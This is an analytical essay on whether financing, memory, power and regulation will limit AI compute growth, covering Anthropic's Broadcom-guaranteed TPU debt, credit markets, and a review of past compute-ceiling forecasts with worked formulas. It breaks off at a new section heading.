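Younger companies such as Anthropic have short financial records, which makes lenders cautious. In vendor-supported financing, a supplier makes a loan safer by promising to cover part of any loss. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU chips for Anthropic.

1. Anthropic committed to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
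2. A special purpose vehicle, meaning a company created for a single transaction, arranged to borrow the purchase price. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks.
3. The special company, called AI XPV Platform, buys the racks of chips and owns them. It draws the loans in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so its debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.
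4. Anthropic pays rent to the company, which uses it to pay interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip company that profits when customers install more TPUs, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

The debt comes in three classes, known as tranches.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
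|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the special company owes $18 billion to A1 and A2 lenders and $4.5 billion to B lenders. If the racks sell for $10 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders get all of it, Broadcom pays them the missing $8 billion, and the B lenders get nothing. If the racks sell for $20 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B lenders get the remaining $2 billion.

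The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

Separate loans finance the data centres that will house Anthropic's chips. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply it to Anthropic. Google promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf committed to finish the buildings and gave Google rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. Even with that support, the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest, which suggests that lenders see a real risk of delay or of gaps in Google's promise.

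Lucent and other equipment makers lent money directly to telecommunications carriers in the 1990s. Broadcom, by contrast, puts up no cash unless Anthropic defaults, so it can support much larger purchases than it could finance itself. But if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would have to pay on the guarantee just as it lost orders and its new Anthropic shares lost value. Google's position is even more complicated because it rents computing to Anthropic, owns shares in it, buys its products and competes with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

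### Could lenders stop first?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its evidence is that investors provided nearly $50 billion for a programme Anthropic had announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders had arranged much of that money before revenue rose sharply in early 2026. They also accepted $4.5 billion of the debt for TPUs without protection from Broadcom.

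That unprotected part was only 13% of the debt, though, and guarantees may be harder to scale up than loans. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028. If each gigawatt needed as much debt as the first deal, they would have to raise almost $700 billion, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to cover the same proportion. Lenders would have to accept less protection as the programme grew, or find more guarantors.

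S&P's Mark Habib warned in October that hyperscalers may carry more AI debt than the public can see, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). Hyperscalers act as guarantors for data-centre projects and smaller AI companies, and some of these obligations may appear neither in their disclosures nor in the deals S&P rates. Habib had no estimate of the hidden amount and saw no reason at that point to change any ratings.

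Eleven days later, S&P lowered its outlook for Meta from stable to negative, a warning that it might cut the company's rating. S&P expected Meta's capital expenditure to stay high, its income from AI to remain limited and its free cash flow to stay negative. Yicai reports that Amazon and Meta both have debt levels close to the point at which S&P would consider a downgrade. A downgrade would make their borrowing more expensive and their guarantees less valuable.

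In the autumn, long-term US government bonds paid their highest interest since 2007, but the extra interest that highly rated companies had to offer on top of that was still near its lowest since 2000. For the largest cloud companies, this extra interest rose somewhat between September 2025 and July 2026 as they issued more bonds. AI infrastructure accounted for 20% of new high-yield bonds, which come from companies with weaker credit, compared with 5% in 2025. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, thought AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stayed this high for more than a quarter or two.

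Some companies that build AI clouds say money is already the main shortage. *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, partner content on The Information, makes this argument using a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three need outside money to build, so they benefit if more investors join in. But the executives did not fully agree with the headline. Lambda's finance chief, Charles Fisher, said the difficulty could be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because customers arrive faster than anyone can build. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins thought lenders would always finance construction for customers with high credit ratings.

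Lenders have plenty of money for projects with a strong customer or guarantor, but much less for others. EconoTimes reported that the yield on CoreWeave's high-yield bonds reached 15%, nearly twice what Anthropic's unprotected lenders accepted. Financing will therefore probably tighten first for the weaker cloud companies. Leading developers would face the same problem if Broadcom, Google or another large guarantor stopped offering support, or if that support no longer reassured lenders.

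### Fewer developers, on rented machines

According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most computing power are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. In its rough estimates for the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that data centres worldwide were running the equivalent of 16 million Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | Share of world total | Who owns most of the machines |
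|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% | Cloud companies |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | over 6% | Cloud companies |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% | xAI |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory | about 2.4 million | 15% | Google and Meta |

The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total, but about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest serves older products such as recommendation systems.

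Developers have since begun to consolidate by renting from one another. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. Forlini reports that by October, Anthropic's deals with xAI's owner, SpaceX, were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. xAI still has its own models and is expanding Colossus 2, so it has not left the frontier as GlobalFoundries left leading-edge chip making. But it has given a rival the use of a machine that was the world's most expensive in 2025.

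Revenue is concentrating too. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. The two American companies can therefore outbid most others for computing.

Epoch AI calculates that once other users have little computing left to give up, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year for the leading developers to keep quadrupling their compute annually. Starting from TrendForce's figure of $1.5 trillion for 2027, spending would have to pass $3 trillion in 2028 and $6 trillion in 2029. S&P's forecast implies that the six companies it covers will spend about $1.5 trillion in each of those years. Epoch AI thinks spending could keep doubling only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

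### Public money and proposed limits

Governments could extend the curve by paying for computing or end it by forbidding further growth. So far, government spending has been small compared with private spending. The largest American support goes to chip factories, and the tax credit for those factories won't cover projects that start after 2026 unless Congress renews it.

The European Union plans to build seven large computing centres, called AI gigafactories, for about €30 billion (roughly $36 billion), according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for a single one-gigawatt data centre. The gigafactories may give European researchers and companies computing they could not otherwise get, but they would add little to the global total. If private lenders withdrew, governments would need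 to spend far more than this to replace them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the US federal government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, they would rise more than sixfold in that time.

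Such a law would limit performance directly, as the Washington treaty did for battleships, and affect spending only indirectly. Developers would have less reason to pay for larger training runs, but they would still need chips to serve customers with their existing models. Liability could matter more to lenders, because a large damages claim would leave a developer with less money for interest payments.

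Courts might also restrict AI development. In November 2026, nonprofit groups in California asked a court to stop five groups of AI developers from building or releasing more capable systems, EconoTimes reports. The nonprofits also want to bar AI systems from directing research into more capable ones. A court order could take effect much sooner than a new law, though the plaintiffs would have to win first.

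### Memory, packaging, electricity and construction

Prices suggest that computing capacity is scarce. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about half of its compute budget on expensive short-term rentals, which pushed it into a loss. A company would not pay such prices if it could easily get more capacity under its long-term contracts.

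Memory is one of the scarcest inputs to AI computing. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that it can fetch data quickly. It made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by early 2026, up from 52% two years earlier. If its price doubled and nothing else changed, the components would cost 63% more and perform no better. Part of the growth in capital expenditure could therefore come from higher prices rather than more computing.

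Manufacturers also need specialised packaging plants, which join the processor and memory into one unit. The International Energy Agency's list of constraints on data centres includes shortages of packaging, memory and electrical equipment, and delays in connecting to the grid (summarised in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, 2026).

Lead times differ greatly between these steps:

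- Installing delivered chips took CoreWeave about three months in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.
- Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years.
- Building a chip factory takes three to five years.

A cloud company with an empty, powered building can add computing quickly if it can get chips. Starting from an empty field takes longer because the site still needs permits, electrical equipment and a grid connection. This is one reason Anthropic used several developers with sites already under way. When the chip factories are full, even a very rich buyer can get more chips only by outbidding someone else.

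The agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI responsible for roughly three-quarters of the increase. AI would then use about 43 more gigawatts of continuous power. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects to reach the low double digits in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts running at full power, its growth would account for nearly a quarter of AI's projected worldwide increase, three years early. Either the agency's projection is too low or some developers will not get the power they are planning for. The agency expects some planned projects to go unbuilt in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia, where planned demand far exceeds what the grid can support.

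## Earlier forecasts of a limit on AI computing and how they fared

People have been trying to predict when exponential growth in AI spending will end since 2018. Most calculated how long spending would take to reach a ceiling, given its growth rate. Their forecasts could therefore be wrong about how fast developers would add compute, the most anyone would spend, or how much compute a dollar would buy.

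### Two forecasts from OpenAI's 2018 trend

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It had doubled about every three and a half months, or grown almost elevenfold a year. Two months later, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford this growth. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's cost at $10 million. If the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, as Carey assumed, the cost of the largest experiment would grow five- to eightfold a year.

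Carey set the ceiling for a private company at $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, which the trend would reach in 2022 or early 2023. The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which the trend would reach in 2023 or 2024. Specialised chips might delay the limit until 2028. Carey called these dates upper bounds on how long the trend could last.

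The trend did stop sooner. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that the company expected it to continue for five years, which would have multiplied compute by about 145,000. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Berg and Ho, or about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. It cost $40 million, one five-hundredth of Carey's ceiling for private spending. Carey was right that the growth could not last, but developers abandoned the trend long before they ran out of money.

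The slowdown was becoming visible by January 2022, when *AI and Compute*, by the Georgetown researchers Lohn and Musser (2022), returned to the question. They used the rates Google charged to rent its TPU chips to estimate the cost of keeping up with the trend. Training a model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date, and a planned model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would have been a year behind the trend.

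Lohn and Musser were right about the slowdown, and their estimate for GPT-4 was reasonable. They calculated that it would need at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice what it used. Their explanation for the slowdown has held up less well. They thought the main obstacle to larger models was arguably the traffic between chips, which must pass results to one another. The largest model they discussed had trained on 4,480 chips. Epoch AI notes that within about three years, xAI had built a cluster of more than 100,000 chips to train Grok 3.

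### Forecasts of what developers would be willing to spend

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when developers could afford enough compute for AI that transforms the economy. This required assuming how much they would be willing to spend over time. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that Cotra assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Leading technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow much more, so by 2040 one of them might put hundreds of billions into a single project, including perhaps $100 billion for the final run. The cost of the most expensive run would therefore double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, after which it could grow only as fast as that economy.

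At that pace, a run would reach the cap in about 2043. Cotra's starting estimate of $1 billion in 2025 was good, although Cotra had come to doubt it after technology shares fell in 2022. Extrapolating from GPT-4's cost at 2.4- to 3.5-fold growth a year gives between $0.4 billion and $1.3 billion for the end of 2025. But the growth Cotra assumed afterwards, about 1.4-fold a year, now looks much too slow. If costs keep growing at recent rates, a run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would reach the cap between 2030 and 2032.

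A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, did worse. In 2022 their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected that cost to double only every 8.4 years afterward. OpenAI was already spending more than $35 million on GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Many of the superforecasters had multiplied known costs by a modest factor, but those costs were out of date because GPT-4's training was still secret.

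In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier, who later led the 2024 study of training costs, made two forecasts of when a training run would cost 1% of US GDP. Costs across 124 models had grown about 3.1-fold a year. If they kept growing at that rate from Google's Minerva, which cost an estimated $3.3 million in 2022, a run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of GDP, in 2032. Cottier's best guess was that growth would slow to 1.6-fold a year from a base of $380 million in 2025, and that a run would reach 1% of GDP in 2040.

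The base of $380 million was about right, since OpenAI spent less than $500 million on all its final training runs in 2024, mostly on GPT-4.5. But the predicted slowdown has not appeared. If costs grew from GPT-4's level at recent rates, a training run would reach $233 billion between 2030 and 2033, much closer to the simple extrapolation than to the best guess.

AlphaGo Zero helps explain both this mistake and OpenAI's. By Cottier's estimate, it cost about 5,000 times as much as a typical notable model of its day, and no model beat its record for about four years. OpenAI's trend looked too steep because it ended with this outlier. Cottier's sample of the largest models began in 2015, so the outlier came near the start and made later growth look too slow.

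### Amodei's $10 billion model

In August 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model" (quoted in Meyer 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). This implies that costs would grow tenfold a year, with no stated limit.

Nobody is known to have trained such a model. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on all its research compute in 2025, so it could not have spent $10 billion on one run. Amodei's remark is more accurate if he meant the price of the machine instead of the share charged to one run, but he did not say which. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, and xAI's Colossus had hardware worth over $7 billion by mid-2025.

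| Forecast | Growth in cost per year | Ceiling | Implied date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | 5.2–7.7 times | $20 billion private, $200 billion public | 2022–2024 | Growth slowed far below both ceilings |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.4 times from 2025 | 1% of US GDP | About 2043 | Costs growing faster |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | 11.5 times at constant prices | US GDP as an outer bound | Break by 2025 at the latest | Growth had already slowed |
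| Cottier, simple trend, 2023 | 3.1 times | $233 billion | 2032 | Still plausible |
| Cottier, best guess, 2023 | 1.6 times from 2025 | $233 billion | 2040 | Costs growing faster |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10 times | None | $10 billion by 2025 | No known run near it |

### Which errors moved the dates

Carey's forecast depended most on how fast the cost of a training run was assumed to grow. The public ceiling was 20,000 times the starting cost. A run would reach it in five to six years at the growth Carey assumed, but would take over eleven at the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues later measured. The other assumptions mattered less. At Carey's growth rate, raising the ceiling tenfold would have added only 1.1 to 1.4 years, and the forecasts based on Carey's fastest and slowest assumptions about the price of compute differ by about one year.

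Several of the spending ceilings were based on incorrect historical figures. Carey's ceiling of 1% of GDP relied on a source that divided the Manhattan Project's total cost by one year's GDP, and Cotra used a similar share. The project's annual cost peaked at 0.4% of GDP. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's annual cost at 2.2% of GDP, but that was its share of federal spending. Using the correct shares would bring Carey's public dates forward by about half a year and Lohn and Musser's Apollo date by about eight months. In Cotra's model, where spending grows slowly, the same correction would bring the cap forward by more than two and a half years.

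Forecasters often misjudged compute per dollar by a wide margin, but these errors rarely moved their predicted dates much. In 2022 Cotra raised the estimate of how much compute a dollar would buy in 2025 nearly tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, because newer chips were faster, large buyers paid less, and developers were using the chips more fully. MIT FutureTech's figures imply about 10^18 FLOP per dollar on rented chips in 2026, so the revision went too far, though developers that own their chips may get twice as much. Lohn and Musser calculated that the cost of a training run would pass US GDP in June 2026 if compute per dollar stayed constant, and in May 2027, only eleven months later, if it doubled every two years.

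Fermi's forecast of an Earth-sized accelerator was wrong mainly about price-performance, because he did not foresee colliding beams. The AI forecasts were wrong mostly about the growth rate. Carey correctly expected growth to slow, as did Lohn and Musser, although no developer had come near a budget limit. Cotra and Cottier expected a further slowdown after 2025, but so far costs have kept rising faster than they expected.

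### Longer waits for each increase

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that spending would slow because larger projects take longer to build. Since nobody knew what a trillion-dollar investment would earn, investors would pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sold, and then decide on the next, rather than commit the full amount at once. Each round would take longer as projects grew.

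| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

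Each tenfold increase in investment thus adds roughly a year to the wait. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the article put its growth at 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to about 2035. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, so one extra year for each tenfold increase would account for less than two years of delay. Epoch AI gets five because a longer wait in one round pushes back all the later ones.

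The size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere, the article gives eight months per tenfold increase as its main estimate and four months as plausible. Its argument also applies only to a developer's total stock of compute. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

The slowdown has not yet appeared in the compute budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are still growing three- to fourfold a year, according to an analysis by You. Some construction is also running ahead of the article's forecast, in which Meta's Hyperion site would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have computing capacity equivalent to 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, which would probably need more than 1.5 gigawatts.

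Investors have also been less willing to wait than the argument assumed. Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases for future years without knowing what its revenue will be. Long lead times have instead led it to pay high prices to rent computing at short notice. It can do this only while others have capacity to give up, so the argument may still prove right about the next few years.

### A slowdown after 2028

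In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, made an argument that depends more on money. He compared the machines available for training at two-year intervals. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. By 2024 the leading machines had 100,000 much faster chips and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. He expected a site at Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 still faster chips in 2026, at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion.

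The performance of these machines was growing about 3.55-fold a year and their cost about 2.35-fold. Continuing the cost trend gives $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought barely possible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become much more capable. If the budget then stopped growing, only cheaper computing would be left, at 1.4-fold a year:

years to repeat the growth of 2022–2028 = ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6

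Compute progress that took six years would not be repeated until about 2050. One objection is that chip suppliers would have to cut their profit margins if demand stalled, making machines cheaper. Nesov answered that even cutting a machine's cost by 60% would save less than three years. Another objection is that a frozen budget might also slow the 1.4-fold improvement, which would push the date later. In discussion he also allowed for some continued growth in budgets, which brought the date forward to about 2045.

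Nesov's figure for 2026 was close. The Abilene machine would match about 1.1 million H100s, and Colossus 2, now the largest known site, matches 1.5 million. His 2028 figure looks harder to reach, because a $140 billion machine would match about 15 million H100s, four times the capacity Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have at the start of that year. Nesov had noticed that companies were saying little about sites that large, and he thought such sites might arrive between 2029 and 2031.

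The money may be easier to find than the site. Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, though that also has to cover serving customers and running experiments. S&P's forecast of nearly flat investment after 2027 supports Nesov's timing, but it doesn't show that the slowdown has begun. Nesov also made an exception for great commercial success. In 2025 he thought a product mildly useful to everyone might earn about $100 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was already equivalent to $68 billion a year, so his exception could apply by 2028.

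### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In its supporting *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated the world's computing supply from chip production. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area, limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Together these would raise the world's stock of AI compute about 2.25-fold a year. The leading developer's share would also grow, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% by the end of 2027.

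| | Dean's forecast | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100s | 16 million |
| World AI compute, end of 2026 | 40 million H100s | About 42 million at recent growth |
| Spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | $957 billion by nine companies, some of it for other uses |
| Leading developer's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion (OpenAI) |
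| Leading developer's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | Probably more (Anthropic) |
| Training run finished in early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Under 10^26 for most Claude models of 2026 |

The forecasts of total supply and company budgets have been very accurate. Anthropic earned about $28.6 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026, so if the fourth quarter only matches the third, those three quarters alone would total more than $45 billion. Dean also correctly identified memory and packaging as bottlenecks. But companies seem to have spent far more than expected for roughly the expected amount of computing. If that is still true after excluding their spending on other things, Dean was too optimistic about price-performance, partly because memory prices rose.

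Dean's forecast was furthest off on the size of training runs. Dean assumed that the leading developer would use 40% of its compute for these runs and only about 5% for research experiments, but called this part of the forecast a best guess. OpenAI's final training runs took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a developer can reach the frontier with runs one-fortieth of the predicted size, although other developers may have trained larger models.

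One of Dean's predictions directly concerns a limit on AI computing and is still unresolved. After 2027, AI chips would use up the spare capacity in leading chip factories, and growth in chip production would fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With the same gains in efficiency, the total computing performance produced annually would grow only about 1.7-fold a year, even if buyers had unlimited money.

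*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a review of the scenario's wider predictions by its creators, found in February 2026 that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July, and they also expect growth in training compute to slow. Most other forecasters had expected slower progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all predicted progress that was too slow, while company leaders had predicted progress that was slightly too fast.

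Dean and Amodei expected much larger training runs than developers are known to have carried out, while most people expected models to be less capable than they turned out to be. Better algorithms would explain both errors, since they let a developer get more capability from a smaller run. For the same reason, the date when training runs become unaffordable is a risky basis for predicting when AI progress will slow.

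## How to forecast a limit on AI computing

A forecaster can estimate when AI spending will reach a limit from current spending, its growth rate, and the most that anyone would pay. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to choose a ceiling appropriate for the payer and to estimate how much more computing developers would get after spending levelled off.

### Time to a ceiling

The formula for how long spending can outgrow a payer's income becomes simpler when the ceiling is a fixed amount of money:

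years to the ceiling = ln (ceiling ÷ present spending) ÷ ln (yearly growth factor)

The ceiling is the most that the payers would be willing to spend in a year. Current spending is also an annual rate, so a forecaster multiplies a quarterly figure by four. Both amounts must cover the same kind of spending. Comparing the cost of a single training run with a ceiling on a company's whole compute budget would give a date far too late.

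Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, and Epoch AI finds that this is growing fourfold annually. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses forecasts from the International Monetary Fund, gives US GDP in 2026 as $32.64 trillion. One percent of that is $326 billion:

ln (326 ÷ 40) ÷ ln 4 = 2.10 ÷ 1.39 = 1.5 years

A ceiling of 3% of GDP gives 2.3 years. Counting from the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would reach 1% of GDP in early 2028 and 3% around the end of that year, so tripling the ceiling delays the date by less than ten months. GDP growth in the meantime hardly matters. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation. Letting the 1% ceiling rise at that rate adds less than a month.

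The growth rate of spending matters much more, as it did in earlier forecasts. If Anthropic's spending doubled each year instead of quadrupling, it would take twice as long to reach any ceiling.

The whole industry spends more, but its spending grows more slowly. Epoch AI expected the industry's capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, with the hyperscalers' spending growing about 70% annually. A trillion dollars is already 3% of US GDP, but world GDP, at $128 trillion, is a fairer comparison because the industry builds and sells in many countries.

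| Who spends | Present spending | Yearly growth factor | Ceiling | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $40 billion | 4 | 1% of US GDP | 1.5 |
| One developer | $40 billion | 4 | 3% of US GDP | 2.3 |
| One developer | $40 billion | 2 | 1% of US GDP | 3.0 |
| One developer | $40 billion | 2 | 3% of US GDP | 4.6 |
| Whole industry | $1 trillion | 1.7 | 1% of world GDP | 0.5 |
| Whole industry | $1 trillion | 1.7 | 3% of world GDP | 2.5 |
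| Whole industry | $1 trillion | 1.7 | 10% of world GDP | 4.8 |

For the industry, tripling the ceiling adds two years. Growth is also less steady than the 70% rate suggests. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle grew 69% in 2025. Company forecasts imply 98% growth in 2026, but the paper estimates only 44% for 2027. At 44% a year, the industry would take 3.7 years to reach 3% of world GDP.

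A developer may also need more computing than its suppliers can provide before it reaches the limit of its own budget. Anthropic's compute bill is about 4% of what the industry invests each year. If the bill quadruples annually while industry investment grows 70%, the bill will equal half of that investment in about three years. The two amounts are not quite comparable, because rent pays for a machine over several years. Still, a forecaster should calculate a date for every plausible limit and focus most on the earliest.

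### After spending levels off

Suppose spending reaches its ceiling and then grows 5% a year. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, the compute developers can buy grows by a factor of 1.05 × 1.49 = 1.56 a year. It doubles every 19 months, whereas the compute in frontier training runs has recently doubled every five months.

Published scenarios differ on how fast investment would grow after a slowdown. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected investment in the largest cluster. In its median scenario, investment grows 20% a year after 2030, when power and chips become scarce. It grows 30% a year in the most aggressive scenario and not at all in the most conservative. The table combines these rates with the recent improvement in chips.

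| Yearly growth in spending | Compute growth factor | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.49 | 21 months | 5.8 years |
| 5% | 1.56 | 19 months | 5.1 years |
| 20% | 1.79 | 14 months | 4.0 years |
| 30% | 1.94 | 13 months | 3.5 years |
| Recent trend in training compute | 5 | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |

Growth in the total stock of chips would slow more gradually than growth in purchases. Suppose the computing power bought each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually and that growth suddenly drops to 1.56-fold. If nobody retires old chips, the stock still grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. This is one reason Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop abruptly if compute growth slows.

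If flat sales also slowed chip improvement to 20% a year, and spending grew 5% a year, compute would take three years to double.

### What one-time gains are worth

Developers could also get more compute for training from changes that work only once. Dividing the logarithm of the gain by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor of compute shows how many years of ordinary growth it replaces:

value in years = ln (gain) ÷ ln (yearly growth factor of compute)

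| Change | Gain | Value at fivefold growth | Value at 1.56-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal developers pool their compute | 5 times | 1.0 year | 3.6 years |
| Suppliers cut the price of complete systems by 60% | 2.5 times | 0.6 years | 2.0 years |
| A developer moves the 40% of its compute that serves users to research and training | 1.67 times | 0.3 years | 1.1 years |
| All three | 21 times | 1.9 years | 6.8 years |

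Each gain equals 3.6 times as many years of growth after the slowdown as before it. Companies that would hardly consider merging while compute grows fivefold a year might find a merger much more attractive once growth had slowed.

All three gains have limits. The five leading developers have unequal amounts of compute, and by Epoch AI's rough estimates for the end of 2025, pooling it would have given OpenAI about 3.4 times its own, equal to nine months of growth at the old pace or 2.7 years at the slower one. A 60% price cut is close to the most that suppliers could offer by giving up their profit margins. The 40% share for users is Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025. A developer that stopped serving users would lose its sales and need another source of money, such as a government.

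### A ceiling that moves with revenue

A fixed share of GDP is a poor ceiling for a company whose sales are growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent about 59 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. If its investors would tolerate spending up to the whole of its revenue, the time left depends on how much faster spending grows than sales:

years to the ceiling = ln (1 ÷ 0.59) ÷ ln (growth factor of spending ÷ growth factor of revenue)

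If spending quadruples each year and revenue triples, Anthropic reaches the limit in 22 months. If revenue only doubles, Anthropic reaches it in nine months. If revenue grows at least fourfold each year, Anthropic never reaches it. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, so the limit has been rising faster than its spending.

There is a feedback behind these numbers. Compute helps a developer build better models and serve more customers, which brings in revenue that can pay for more compute. If sales are the only source of money, the growth of spending follows from two ratios:

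growth factor of spending = revenue per dollar of the previous year's compute × share of revenue spent on compute

At fourfold growth, Anthropic would have spent about $2.5 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2025. Its revenue a year later was $17 billion, or $6.80 per dollar of that spending. Multiplying $6.80 by 0.59, the ratio of compute spending to revenue, gives the fourfold growth. At the same ratio, spending could double annually if a dollar of compute brought in only $3.40 a year later. At $1.70 spending would stop growing, and below that it would shrink. Earlier compute did not generate all of this revenue, so revenue per dollar of compute is only a rough measure of the return. But anyone with a company's accounts can track this measure, and it would fall before a budget financed by sales did.

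### Why GATE recommends so much investment

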